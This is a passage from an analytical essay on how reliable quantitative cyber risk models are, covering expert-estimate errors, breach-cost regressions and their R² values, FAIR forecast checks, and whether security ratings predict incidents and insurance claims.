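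Tripling the experts' estimate of the worst-case loss in a PERT curve multiplies the average loss by 2.65, while tripling their estimate of the minimum loss raises it by less than 2%. Nearly all of an error in the worst case therefore reaches the average. Harner and colleagues say that a PERT curve "amplifies any error" in the experts' guesses, but that is too strong for the average, which grows proportionally less than the worst-case estimate.

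Errors in different factors also multiply together. If a model multiplies ten factors and each is 20% too high, the result is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times the true value. If each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of 1.2, and the errors are independent, many of them cancel. On a logarithmic scale the errors add, and the typical sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number, so the typical combined error is a factor of 1.2 to the power √10, or about 1.8.

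Real errors probably lie somewhere between these two cases. With *n* factors and a correlation of *r* between the logarithms of any two errors, the typical combined error is 1.2 raised to the power √(*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)).

| Correlation between the errors | Typical combined error with ten factors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 times |
| 0.2 | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 3.9 times |
| 1 | 6.2 times |

Even a weak correlation between experts' errors makes the results considerably less reliable. Experts can easily err in the same direction because they read the same vendors' reports, follow the same news and may be answering the same badly worded question. The median loss in Feedly's media data was 30 times higher than in Cyentia's data, so anyone who learns about breaches mainly from the news is likely to overestimate their cost.

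Cooke and his co-authors cite research on older studies in other fields, which found that very few experts had strongly correlated errors across questions. This is some evidence that one expert's errors in estimating several factors won't be strongly correlated, but many experts could still make the same mistake on one factor.

Adding more experts does not correct an error they share. For the conditions tested at Baltic Cyber Shield, the 15 experts' average estimate was 81.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 73.9% to 88.6%. If 100 experts had given answers with the same average and spread, the interval would have narrowed to about 78% to 84%. The estimate would have looked more precise but still been more than twice the observed rate.

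### When the inputs depend on each other

Correct estimates can also give a wrong result if the analyst ignores how they vary together. Suppose the company's experts are right that thefts average 0.28 a year and cost $2.02 million each on average, but a capable gang is active in half of all years. Both figures are 50% higher in those years and 50% lower in the others. The expected loss is then (1.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5)/2, or 1.25, times the original estimate, which is $711,000. If the cost per theft is instead 50% lower in the years with more thefts and 50% higher in the others, the expected loss is 0.75 times the original estimate, or $426,000.

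Harner and colleagues would replace separate estimates of frequency and severity with a causal model, in which experts estimate how one condition affects another. In their example, a company's readiness for phishing depends on staff training, staff turnover and the spam filter, and good training helps more if people stay. A causal model can represent this dependence directly, but it needs more estimates. If each of the three conditions is either good or bad, there are eight combinations, and experts must estimate the probability of readiness for each one unless the company has data.

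### Why more simulation does not help

A Monte Carlo simulation can show how uncertain inputs combine, but it adds no information about attackers or breaches beyond what the analyst enters. Running it for longer reduces only the random sampling error. In the worked example, the average from 10,000 simulated years is typically within about $14,000 of $569,000, and a million years reduces that margin to about $1,400. By contrast, changing the worst case to $30 million moves the average by $940,000.

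A simulation can make the result look more certain than it is. Analysts usually draw each input separately, so a high draw for one factor is often offset by a low draw for another. This is appropriate if the experts' errors are independent. If the experts tend to be too high or too low on everything, their errors will not cancel in reality as they do in the simulation, and the simulated range will be too narrow. Analysts can draw correlated inputs instead, but then someone has to estimate the correlations.

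### Finding the estimates that matter

Harner and colleagues also complain that managers cannot tell how much each expert estimate contributes to the result. Analysts usually address this with sensitivity analysis, changing one estimate while holding the others fixed to see how far the result moves. The table shows the results for the larger estimates in the worked example.

| Estimate doubled | New expected annual loss |
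|---|---|
| None | $569,000 |
| Most likely loss per theft | $663,000 |
| Maximum chance of success | $772,000 |
| Maximum number of attempts | $804,000 |
| Most likely number of attempts | $882,000 |
| Most likely chance of success | $893,000 |
| Maximum loss per theft | $1.04 million |

The worst-case loss matters most, so the company might ask a lawyer about recent settlements before researching the number of attempts. The uncertainty of each estimate also matters, because an influential figure that the company knows well needs no further research. Experts may disagree more about amounts than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found this pattern when experts estimated how much AI would help attackers.

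Expert estimates are defensible as a starting point. The company doesn't need nine accurate estimates if it can find the one or two that could change its decision and collect better data on those.

But changing estimates one at a time can make a decision look safer than it is. The $200,000 control pays for itself only if the expected loss is above $400,000. If the true number of attempts, chance of success and loss per theft are all 11% lower than the staff think, the expected loss falls to about $400,000. An analyst who suspects that the estimates share a bias should also change them all together.

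A single large error could have the same effect. The estimate at Baltic Cyber Shield was 2.4 times the observed success rate. If the company's staff had overestimated their whole range for the chance of success by the same factor, the true expected loss would be about $234,000.

Sensitivity analysis also covers only the factors already in the model. At Baltic Cyber Shield, the researchers treated all seven types of machine as having the same conditions, so the experts' model gave them all the same 80.5% chance of a successful attack. The observed rates ranged from 5.6% to 77.8% across the types. Holm and colleagues concluded that the model left out important variables. They asked the experts which ones and got five different suggestions, each made by only one person.

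## How much of the variation in breach losses models explain

Like the experts' model at Baltic Cyber Shield, a model of breach costs can leave out important variables and predict similar costs for breaches that turn out to cost very different amounts. If recorded losses are the better basis for models, models based on them should predict higher costs for the breaches that turn out to be more expensive. Researchers usually measure this with R², the share of the variation in costs that a model explains.

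### What R² measures

R² compares a model's errors with the errors of someone who predicts the average cost for every breach:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

Suppose three breaches cost $1 million, $2 million and $6 million, an average of $3 million, and a model predicts $2 million, $3 million and $4 million. With costs in millions of dollars, the model's squared errors are 1, 1 and 4, which add up to 6. The squared differences from the average are 4, 1 and 9, which add up to 14. R² is therefore 1 − 6/14, or about 57%. A perfect model scores 100%, and a model that does worse than predicting the average for every breach scores below zero.

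A model usually scores higher on the breaches used to build it than on new ones, because it partly fits patterns that occurred in those breaches by chance. A stricter test is to fit the model to some of the breaches and calculate R² on the rest.

### Cost per record

The simplest model multiplies the number of records exposed by a fixed cost per record. The Ponemon Institute, the research firm behind IBM's annual breach-cost report, calculated that cost by dividing a year's total losses by the total number of records exposed. Its 2013 data covered 54 US breaches that exposed 1.55 million records and caused $291.8 million in losses, or $188 per record. The 2014 figure, from 61 breaches, was $201.

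Jay Jacobs, who later co-founded Cyentia Institute, tested this model in a 2014 Data Driven Security blog post, *Analyzing Ponemon Cost of Data Breach*. The model explained 13% of the variation in costs in the 2013 data and 2% in the 2014 data. For comparison, Jacobs found that a person's height explains about 25% of the variation in weight.

A fixed cost per record implies that a very small breach costs almost nothing, so Jacobs fitted straight lines that include a starting cost. The 2013 line, $2.33 million plus $107 per record, explained 29% of the variation in losses. The 2014 line, $2.86 million plus $103 per record, explained 24%. The lines also give reason to doubt the reported rise in cost per record from $188 to $201, since the cost of each extra record fell slightly and the difference between the years could easily have been chance.

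His best model used the natural logarithms of both quantities and combined the two years:

ln(cost) = 7.68 + 0.758 × ln(records)

In this formula, doubling the number of records raises the cost by about 69%, so the cost per record falls from $276 for a breach of 5,000 records to $134 for one of 100,000. The formula explained 51% of the variation in the logarithm of cost.

### Larger datasets

Sasha Romanosky, a policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, instead used Advisen's database to study 12,000 incidents. He found that a typical breach cost about $200,000 and that most incidents cost a company less than 0.4% of its annual revenue (summarised in RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses*, 2016).

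*The True Cost of a Data Breach* (Jorion and Freund, 2023) reports that Romanosky's regression explained 46% of the variation in losses among 265 breaches. The regression included the number of records, the company's revenue, any earlier breaches, whether the breach was malicious, whether it led to a lawsuit, and the type of organisation. Jorion and Freund report that only the number of records was statistically significant.

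Natalie Jorion and Jack Freund, the co-author of the FAIR textbook, worked for BitSight, which sells security ratings. They tested the earlier models on 1,101 breaches from Advisen. Assuming a cost of $180 per record explained 8% of the variation in cost, and Jacobs's formula explained 13%. They then fitted a new formula of the same type, which explained 29%. Cost rises much more slowly with breach size in their formula, where ten times as many records means 2.1 times the cost, compared with 5.7 times in Jacobs's.

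Jorion and Freund then used an automated procedure to choose from 13 further variables, which raised the figure to 36%. A separate model for the 164 breaches from 2019 onwards, with ransomware added to the candidate variables, explained 42%. Some of that 42% probably comes from searching through so many variables in so few breaches. Even if none of the 15 candidates were related to cost, a regression containing all of them would explain about 9% of the variation by chance. Jorion and Freund acknowledge that they did not cross-validate the models and that it is unclear whether the models can predict future events.

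Theriot and Gowan worked at RiskLens, the FAIR software company that Jones co-founded. They fitted their models to 70% of the breaches and tested them on the other 30%. They modelled primary response costs, fines and judgments, and secondary response costs separately, because different things drive them. A breach with 10% more records has about 5% higher primary costs but only about 2% higher fines.

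| Model | Breaches | Inputs | Variation explained | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs, cost per record | Ponemon: 54 (2013), 61 (2014) | Records | 13%, 2% | Same breaches |
| Jacobs, straight line | Ponemon: 54 (2013), 61 (2014) | Records | 29%, 24% | Same breaches |
| Jacobs, logarithms | Ponemon: 115 | Records | 51% | Same breaches |
| Romanosky | Advisen: 265 | Records and five others | 46% | Same breaches |
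| Jorion and Freund, $180 per record | Advisen: 1,101 | Records | 8% | Different dataset |
| Jorion and Freund, Jacobs's formula | Advisen: 1,101 | Records | 13% | Different dataset |
| Jorion and Freund, refitted formula | Advisen: 1,101 | Records | 29% | Same breaches |
| Jorion and Freund, more inputs | Advisen: 1,101 | Records, lawsuit, employees, Fortune 500 status, finance industry, earlier breaches | 36% | Same breaches |
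| Jorion and Freund, before 2019 | Advisen: 937 | Records, lawsuit, personal data, Fortune 500 status, finance industry, employees | 37% | Same breaches |
| Jorion and Freund, 2019 onwards | Advisen: 164 | Records, lawsuit, personal data, employees | 42% | Same breaches |
| Theriot and Gowan, primary response costs | Advisen: 115 | Records, revenue, attacker, data type, industry | 54–56% | Held-out breaches |
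| Theriot and Gowan, fines and judgments | Advisen: 371 | As above, plus region | 38–39% | Held-out breaches |
| Theriot and Gowan, secondary response costs | Advisen: 698 | As above, plus region | 28% | Held-out breaches |

The last three rows show the best of four regression methods for each type of cost. The lower figure in each range is R², and the higher is a more lenient measure that ignores any error common to all the predictions.

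The best held-out result, for primary costs, is also the least certain, because the 30 per cent of 115 breaches held out for testing is about 35, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way. Theriot and Gowan conclude that splitting losses by type of cost gives better estimates of the total, but they report scores only for each type, not for the total.

Their results also show how a small sample can mislead. The ordinary regression estimated that primary costs at professional services firms were 51 times as high as in the comparison group of other industries, and the effect was highly significant, but the dataset contained only four such firms. The method that scored best on held-out breaches removed the industry effect and relied almost entirely on the number of records and the company's revenue.

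### What half of the variation is worth

A model has to explain 75% of the variation in breach losses to halve their spread, because the spread that remains is √(1 − R²) times the original. Explaining half of the variation leaves about 71% of the spread. R² also indicates how well a model can rank breaches. If the logarithms of predicted and actual costs follow a joint normal distribution, the chance of correctly picking the costlier of two random breaches is 1/2 + arcsin(√R²)/π.

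| R² | Reduction in spread | Chance of picking the costlier breach |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 15% | 68% |
| 42% | 24% | 72% |
| 54% | 32% | 76% |
| 75% | 50% | 83% |

The best of these models would put about a quarter of all pairs in the wrong order, compared with half for a coin toss.

For a breach of 25,000 records, Jacobs's formula gives a loss of about $4.7 million. Its errors have a standard deviation of 0.523 on the logarithmic scale, so the 95% range runs from about $1.7 million to $13 million, a factor of e^(1.96 × 0.523), or 2.8, in each direction. Without the record count, the range would extend by a factor of about 4.3 in each direction.

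R² is the share of variation a model explains, so the size of the model's errors also depends on how much the losses vary. Jacobs's formula and Theriot and Gowan's model of primary costs both explain a little over half of the variation, but a typical prediction is off by a factor of about 1.5 in Jacobs's data and 5.3 in Theriot and Gowan's. Breach costs varied much less in Jacobs's data, which came from Ponemon, partly because Ponemon left out breaches of more than 100,000 records.

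Across Theriot and Gowan's three types of cost, the median errors range from 1.23 to 1.79 on the logarithmic scale, or factors of about 3.4 to 6, depending on the method. At the upper end, half of the predictions are too high or too low by a factor of about six or more.

Theriot and Gowan describe two settlements that a model based only on the number of records would rank in the wrong order. Quest Diagnostics, a medical testing company, paid $195,000 after a 2016 breach of 34,000 health records. Aetna, a health insurer, paid $19 million after a software error exposed 12,000 health records in 2017.

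### Logarithms and dollars

Most of the better results in the table come from predicting the logarithm of cost. On that scale, predicting $200,000 for a $100,000 breach is as large an error as predicting $200 million for a $100 million breach, even though the second error is a thousand times larger in dollars.

A good fit on one scale can therefore be a mediocre fit on the other. When Jacobs switched from cost per record to logarithms, the average error fell only from $2.69 million to $2.41 million, about 10%. The average breach in his data cost $5.6 million. Jorion and Freund may also have mixed the scales when they compared Jacobs's formula with their own. They write his formula to give dollars and theirs to give a logarithm, so the difference in scale may explain some of the gap between 13% and 29%.

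Cost per record predicts losses poorly even within the range of breach sizes it is meant for. Cyentia's *Exaggeration per record* reports that estimates based on Ponemon's 2025 figures are off by 100% or more about 74% of the time, and by 1,000% or more about 37% of the time. If these are percentages of the actual loss, as the title suggests, almost all of these errors are overestimates, because an underestimate cannot be off by more than 100%. In its illustration, however, Cyentia measures the error against the estimate, which makes it unclear how the percentages were calculated.

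A model that predicts the logarithm of cost also tends to give a figure closer to the median cost than the mean. The difference is small in Jacobs's data, where the predicted $4.7 million for 25,000 records corresponds to a mean of about $5.4 million. The errors are much larger for Theriot and Gowan's secondary costs, and if they follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the mean would be about 34 times the predicted amount. A company that used that prediction as its average loss would badly underestimate its annualised loss expectancy. The raw costs of 602 breaches in Romanosky's data have a similar gap, with a median of $170,000 and a mean of $5.87 million, according to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's review *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020).

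### Predicting later losses

Theriot and Gowan's held-out breaches came from the same years as the rest of their data. Insurers need to predict future losses, which is harder because attacks change. Jorion and Freund found that being a Fortune 500 company or a financial firm was associated with higher costs before 2019, but neither variable appears in their model for later breaches.

*Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2024) tests whether sorting incidents into types, as most insurers and regulators do, helps predict how much the next year's incidents will cost. The study covered seven classifications and more than 165,000 Advisen events from 2008 to 2021, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Why cyber risk classifications may be mispricing insurance cover*. The researchers fitted each model to five years of losses, tested it on the following year, then moved everything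 forward by a year and repeated.

They used scores that compare the whole predicted distribution with the actual loss. A forecast scores better when its distribution is both narrow and close to that loss. They did not use R², which becomes unreliable when a few enormous losses dominate the variation. As a control, they also assigned incidents to categories at random.

The models with real categories were often statistically indistinguishable from those with random categories or none. Malavasi and colleagues conclude that insurers should use incident types to predict how often losses occur, but not how large they are. They also warn against relying on a variable just because it was significant in the data used to fit a model. Their simulations show that the kind of test they used can miss real differences, so the categories may help a little. The result still weakens the case for the common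 practice of choosing a loss distribution by incident type.

Stock prices are even harder to explain. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) compared how companies' shares moved after cyber incidents with how they would normally have moved. Company characteristics such as size and age explained 1.7% of the variation in one regression and 7.5% in another. These figures are not directly comparable with the others because share prices reflect investors' expectations as well as the cost of the breach.

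### What the models take as given

All the regressions in the table cover only breaches with a recorded cost, so the company in the worked example cannot use them to estimate how likely a theft is. It also cannot use them to judge whether the $200,000 control would reduce the damage, because none of their inputs describes the victim's security.

Several inputs are known only after the breach. A company can count the records in its database, but a thief might take all of them or only a few. Under Jorion and Freund's refitted formula, losing a million records costs about 3.3 times as much as losing 25,000. The company also doesn't know in advance whether a breach will lead to legal proceedings. In Jorion and Freund's models, a breach before 2019 that led to legal proceedings costs 5.0 times as much as a similar one that didn't. For breaches from 2019 onwards, it costs 2.4 times as much.

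This is less of a problem for Jorion and Freund, who wanted to fill in missing costs in records of past breaches. Someone who uses the same formula to forecast the cost of a breach first has to estimate the number of stolen records and the chance of a lawsuit, which often means asking an expert.

Theriot and Gowan estimate the chance that a breach will lead to fines or secondary costs. Their model correctly predicts whether there will be a fine 89% of the time, but always predicting "no fine" would be right 87.6% of the time because only 12.4% of the breaches led to one. For secondary costs, the model is right 77% of the time, and always predicting "no" would be right 76.6% of the time. A better measure is how often the model gives a higher probability to a breach that led to such a loss than to one that did not. It does so 80% of the time for fines and 70% for secondary costs, so its estimates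 are somewhat informative.

Missing cost data limits all the Advisen studies. Only 1.8% of the breaches with a record count in Jorion and Freund's data also had a recorded cost. Older breaches were more likely to have one, and healthcare breaches less likely, so the breaches in the regression are probably not typical of the rest. Theriot and Gowan add that lawyers increasingly tell investigators not to write a final report on a breach. They cite Palsson, Gudmundsson and Shetty, who concluded that Advisen's data was not detailed enough to predict costs with high accuracy. Theriot and Gowan reply that the earlier study used the whole database, while theirs used only data breaches, but their own prediction errors suggest that this selection does not solve the problem.

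### When a wide range is enough

Jones's advice to banks to stop chasing precision applies here too. A company might want to know whether $5 million of insurance would cover the theft of 25,000 records. Taken at face value, Jacobs's formula gives about a 45% chance that the cost would exceed $5 million and about a 1% chance that it would exceed $15 million. The 95% range is wide, from $1.7 million to $13 million, but the company can still see that a $5 million policy might well fall short.

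The whole range can also be too high or too low. Jorion and Freund's refitted formula gives a loss of about $560,000 for the same 25,000 records, assuming its output is in millions of dollars, as its coefficients suggest. That is less than an eighth of Jacobs's estimate and well below his range. On their figures, $5 million of insurance looks ample. Before the company can use either range, it has to decide whether it resembles the companies in Ponemon's sample or those in Advisen's database.

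The recorded losses also suggest that experts should give wider ranges. If Theriot and Gowan's errors for fines follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 90% range runs from one twentieth of the prediction to 20 times it, so the top is about 400 times the bottom. In the worked example, the staff's range for the cost of a theft was $100,000 to $10 million, a ratio of 100. The staff have information about their company that the regression doesn't include, but they would need to know the company very well to justify a range that narrow.

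Kovrr, which sells cyber risk models, offers a different defence in *What a Cyber Risk Number Cannot Tell You* (2026). It argues that a figure can still be useful for ranking risks or tracking them over time if it is always wrong by the same factor. This is true, but the condition can easily fail. Cost per record, for example, tends to underestimate losses from small breaches and overestimate losses from large ones, so it can rank them in the wrong order.

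A model can have a low R² and still be good, because some of the variation it leaves unexplained may be luck, such as which judge hears a lawsuit. A life insurer's tables explain little of the variation in when individual customers die, but the insurer can still price policies well if the tables accurately predict how many die each year. Similarly, a model that explains 30% of the variation in breach costs could still get the average and the range right. Only comparing many of its forecasts with actual costs can show whether it does.

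### Scoring FAIR forecasts against outcomes

Resilience's *Frequency modeling alone can’t validate a FAIR estimate* points out that FAIR has no built-in way to check its forecasts against what happened. Resilience, which sells insurance and its own risk models, says most vendors never learn whether the losses they modelled occurred. Even a test on 100 companies would often miss a large error, such as forecasting a 10% chance when the true chance is 15%.

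The FAIR Institute's *How to Assess Quality in Cyber Risk Forecasting* proposes a simpler check on threat event frequency. An analyst counts losses at similar companies and divides by an assumed success rate to estimate the number of attempts. The estimate depends on that rate, so ten losses imply 100 attempts if one in ten succeeds, but only 50 if one in five does. In the paper's example, the company had overestimated attacks by cybercriminals and underestimated attacks by insiders. The example illustrates the procedure and gives no accuracy scores.

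The closest thing to a public test concerns the size of losses. The FAIR Institute and the software company Safe Security use a detailed loss model, FAIR-MAM, to publish cost estimates for well-known attacks. One estimate covers the February 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes payments for the US health system. Its parent company, UnitedHealth, first expected the attack to cost up to $1.6 billion that year. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR MAM Analysis* put the most likely eventual cost at more than $2 billion, with an upper bound of more than $3 billion.

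Healthcare Dive (2025) reported that the cost in 2024 alone was $3.1 billion. The FAIR analysts were therefore right that UnitedHealth's first forecast was too low, and their estimate was closer. But this is weak evidence for FAIR, because the analysts made their estimate after UnitedHealth had disclosed $872 million in costs, and they used the company's forecast as an input. Their upper bound was also "$3 billion-plus", which no outcome could have exceeded.

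The estimate was also partly right for the wrong reasons. The FAIR Institute expected the extra cost to come from things UnitedHealth had not yet counted, such as lawsuits, fines and support for people whose data was stolen. But some of it came from business disruption, which UnitedHealth had counted but underestimated. *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists $867 million for business disruption in 2024, about twice UnitedHealth's highest forecast of $450 million for lost revenue.

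A single case could not establish the model's accuracy, but the FAIR Institute had modelled 22 attacks on single companies and 15 on suppliers by the time of its 2024 interview *FAIR-MAM One Year Out*. The interview lists lessons from these cases but gives no accuracy score. The institute describes the estimates as ["ballpark"](FAIR Institute) figures.

Some of the published ranges are specific enough to test. The FAIR Institute's *How Material Is that Hack of Roku, Henry Schein, VF Corp* includes these:

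| Company attacked | Minimum | Most likely | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roku | $96,000 | $340,000 | $892,000 |
| HCA Healthcare | $1.7 million | $4.3 million | $11 million |
| VF Corporation | $700,000 | $6.1 million | $19.4 million |
| Mr. Cooper Group | $28.8 million | $48.9 million | $105.2 million |
| Henry Schein | $119 million | $121 million | $144 million |

Scoring the estimates would require final costs, and Roku had released no figures. How much the analysts already knew would also matter, since Mr. Cooper, a mortgage company, had reported $27 million in costs and set aside another $20 million, a total close to the "most likely" estimate.

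Forecasters outside FAIR have also published tests of their forecasts against actual outcomes. Cyentia's *Backtesting Incident Frequency Forecasts* refitted the firm's model to data ending in June 2021, June 2022 and June 2023, and compared each forecast with the number of incidents in the following year. All three outcomes fell within the forecast's confidence interval, although the model did not predict a steep rise in incidents after June 2022.

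*A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (Peters and Eian, 2026) is the closest test of FAIR's frequency component. Peters and Eian work for Mnemonic, a Norwegian security company that monitors clients' computers. They trained a model on monitoring data from 110,924 machines at 23 organisations instead of asking experts to estimate loss event frequency. Each week, the model estimated the chance that each machine would appear in a security incident the following week.

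About 90% of the time, the model gave a higher incident probability to a machine that went on to have an incident than to one that did not. Its probabilities were well calibrated on average, though noticeably worse in one week. The strongest predictor was whether the machine had been in an incident the week before.

These results show that part of FAIR can be tested, but they do not validate expert estimates, because the model tested does not use them. An incident in Mnemonic's data is not necessarily a loss, or even a confirmed break-in, and the study does not estimate costs. The data also covers only 12 weeks, which is too short to test forecasts of rare disasters.

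The model was much less reliable for whole groups of machines. The number of incidents varied far more than it would if each machine's risk were independent, with a dispersion of 37 where independence would give about 1. If that figure is a ratio of variances, as is usual, the real spread was about six times as wide as the model implied. Peters and Eian suspect that machines share risks that the model does not capture. A company that added up the individual probabilities could estimate the average number of incidents correctly but greatly underestimate the number in its worst weeks.

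## Whether measured security predicts incidents and losses

The regressions on breach costs leave out the victim's security, so they cannot show whether better-defended companies lose less. Comparing losses between companies with stronger and weaker security is the closest thing to a test of validity, but it is hard to make sure the companies are otherwise similar.

### Threat, exposure, security and harm

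*More Security, less Harm?* (von Skarczinski, Dreissigacker and Teuteberg, 2022) summarises a causal model from Woods and Böhme's *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", 2021). The model has four factors, with threat, exposure and security affecting the fourth, harm. Threat is the activity of attackers. It is the only one of the three that harm requires, so a company with weak defences suffers no harm if nobody attacks it. Exposure amplifies the effect of a threat, because more internet-facing machines give attackers more ways in and more valuable data gives them more to steal. Security reduces the effect by keeping attackers out or limiting what they can do once inside. A more detailed version of the model adds compromise, the point at which an attacker gets in.

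Security, threat, exposure and harm are latent factors, so researchers can't observe them directly and must rely on indicators. A competent security team tends to install updates quickly, close unused network ports and retire old software. Each habit is a sign of good security, but a company can have one of them and still be badly defended. Similarly, a count of attempted attacks might indicate threat, the number of internet addresses exposure, and an insurance claim harm.

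These factors resemble those in the FAIR tree, but Woods and Böhme's model is meant for data on many companies, which researchers can use to estimate how strongly each factor affects harm.

### How security can seem to cause incidents

Woods and Böhme show that simple comparisons can make companies that spend more on security, or install more updates, look more likely to be compromised. Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 large firms and 1,000 small ones. Criminals attack the large firms more often, and those firms are also more likely to spend heavily on security. The table shows how many firms in each group would have an incident in a year.

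| | High security spending | Low security spending |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 160 of 800 (20%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Small firms | 8 of 200 (4%) | 48 of 800 (6%) |
| All firms | 168 of 1,000 (16.8%) | 108 of 1,000 (10.8%) |

Among both large and small firms, those that spend heavily on security have a third fewer incidents than others of their size. Across all firms, heavy spenders have 56% more incidents, but this comparison is misleading because most of them are large, most of the others are small, and large firms have more incidents. Size is a confounder, meaning that it affects both spending and incidents. Comparing firms of the same size removes the problem, and a regression that includes size does much the same.

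The real effect of company size may be larger than in this example. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) found that the cyber insurer's customers with annual revenue of $100 million to $500 million made claims 6.7 times as often as those with less than $25 million.

The threat a company faces is harder to look up than its revenue. Woods and Sezaneh Seymour reviewed 18 studies of security controls in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024). They write that financial firms have many incidents despite investing in the best defences, because criminals target them more. A researcher with no measure of threat could conclude that the defences don't work.

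Poor indicators can also hide a real effect. Suppose half of large firms are well defended, with an incident rate of 20%, and half are badly defended, with a rate of 30%. If a questionnaire item misclassifies 30% of each group, the firms that look secure will have a rate of 23% and the others 27%, so the measured difference will be four percentage points instead of ten. Using the majority answer from three such items would raise it to 5.7 points if their errors were independent.

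This may be why Woods and Böhme found that security matters more in studies with several indicators. They report that indicators of security are important in explaining why some organisations are compromised more than others, once a study accounts for threat and exposure. They still concluded that the evidence available in 2021 could not show which security measures reduce harm.

Studies that use many security indicators don't always find that the indicators explain much. In one study of web hosting companies that Woods and Seymour reviewed, the number of domains and internet addresses a host managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse, such as phishing sites on its network. Adding tens of security indicators explained only another 3 percentage points, or about a tenth of the remaining variation. Some of the 71% simply reflects size, since a host with ten times as many websites will tend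 to have ten times as many phishing sites even if it is equally secure.

### German firms with costly incidents

Von Skarczinski and his co-authors, one of whom worked for the consultancy PwC, tested a version of the model on a telephone survey of 5,000 German firms from 2018 and 2019. Of these, 2,004 had experienced a cyber incident in the previous year, 996 gave a cost for the most severe one, and 493 answered all the questions the model needed. Most of the incidents were small, typically costing about €2,400.

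The researchers used a path model, a set of linked regressions, to trace how security might affect costs. They separated basic technical measures, such as backups and password rules, from advanced ones, such as penetration tests and simulated failures. Their measure of technical damage combined the length of the outage and the number of systems affected. A firm one standard deviation higher on advanced measures had 0.27 standard deviations less technical damage, compared with 0.116 less for basic measures. One standard deviation more technical damage went with costs 0.445 standard deviations higher.

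Multiplying the coefficients along the path gives the size of the link between security and costs. For advanced measures, this is 0.27 × 0.445, or 0.12 standard deviations. The model uses the logarithm of cost, which has a standard deviation of 1.9, so this corresponds to costs about 20% lower. For basic measures, costs are about 9% lower. The researchers found no significant effect of security on costs except through technical damage.

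These links are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would be unlikely to produce them, but the model explained only 19% of the variation in technical damage and 23% of the variation in the logarithm of cost. Much of the 23% comes from the technical damage itself, which a firm learns about only after an attack.

The study can't show whether security prevents incidents, because all 493 firms in it had already had one. It may also hide some of the benefit of security. If good defences stop minor attacks, the incidents that well-defended firms report will be the serious ones that got through. The phone interviewers asked about past incidents but current security measures, and some firms may have added those measures because of the incident. The answers also depended on the respondent's job. IT staff reported better security and higher costs than other employees did, but less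 technical damage.

### Ratings from outside the company

Firms such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard sell security ratings based on scans of companies' internet-facing systems. The scans can detect out-of-date software or open ports without a company's cooperation, but they cannot detect most of what happens inside its network. Insurers can compare the ratings with insurance claims without relying on what companies say about their own security.

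In 2024, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re compared Bitsight's data with more than 1,000 claims in a dataset of over 62,000 companies. Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, reported that the worst fifth of companies, judged by the external data alone, were 3.17 times as likely to make a claim as the best fifth. Adding information such as revenue, industry and location raised the ratio to 6.93.

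Even a ratio this large can be of little help in predicting whether a single company will make a claim. Suppose there were exactly 1,000 claims, each from a different company, and the claim rate rose by the same factor from each fifth to the next. With the external data alone, about 0.8% of the best fifth and 2.6% of the worst fifth would have made a claim. Chance would almost never produce such a gap among so many companies. Yet more than 97% of the worst fifth would have made no claim, and which fifth a company belonged to would explain only about 0.3% of the variation in who claimed. Adding the extra information about the companies would raise this to about 0.7%.

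An insurer can still profit from a model that explains so little, as in life insurance. Gallagher Re found that dropping the worst fifth of companies would cut the loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) by 16%. If those companies paid a fifth of the premiums, they caused about a third of the losses. That is valuable to an insurer with thousands of customers, but it gives a single company little basis for predicting its own losses.

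Much of the predictive power also comes from company size. Revenue was the strongest predictor of claims, followed by the number of internet addresses. If the external data behind the 3.17 ratio includes the number of addresses, as seems likely, even that ratio partly compares large companies with small ones.

The insurance broker Marsh McLennan had carried out similar studies with two competing ratings companies, both published in 2022. In the Bitsight study, Bitsight's overall rating was the best predictor of claims, followed by how quickly a company installed updates. In the SecurityScorecard study, update speed again came second, behind a score for the security of staff devices and their software. This agreement between two separate sets of scans is encouraging, although the same broker was involved in both studies.

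Dingchen Ning's research gives two reasons for caution about such studies. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a report for an association of insurance companies, includes his summary of data from a large US broker. Companies with worse ratings or past incidents were more likely to buy cyber insurance, so companies with claims data are not typical of companies overall. Ning also warns that ratings companies adjust scores retrospectively after incidents. A study that used the adjusted scores would overstate how well ratings predict breaches, because the breaches themselves had lowered some of the scores.

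All the companies behind these studies stand to gain from a positive result, since Bitsight and SecurityScorecard sell the ratings and brokers sell advice based on them. Insurers seem less convinced. Ning found that they relied mainly on companies' own questionnaire answers when deciding whom to cover, and that ratings did not meaningfully affect small firms' premiums. This may be partly because many insurers did not have access to the ratings.

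### Attack pressure and exposure

Studies of claims rarely measure threat separately. In 2025, Matsukawa, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, did so for 2,014 organisations in *A Data-Driven View of Cyber Risk Structure*. The study used the company's monitoring software to score how heavily each organisation was attacked and how exposed it was through software flaws, misconfigurations and accessible services. The exposure score therefore includes some signs of poor security. The outcome was the number of months in which the software detected activity typical of the late stages of an attack, such as data theft.

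Attack pressure correlated with these "damage months" at 0.545, so it explains about 30% of the variation. Exposure correlated with them at 0.200, which explains 4%. More exposed organisations were also attacked more, with a correlation of 0.286. The partial correlation between exposure and damage, calculated from these three figures to hold attack pressure constant, is only 0.055. With 2,014 organisations, that is still statistically significant, but exposure explains only 0.3% of the remaining variation.

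The pattern was stronger among the organisations that were attacked most than it was on average. In that group, those with low exposure had about 30% fewer damage months than those with high exposure. This fits Woods and Böhme's model, in which exposure matters more when the threat is greater.

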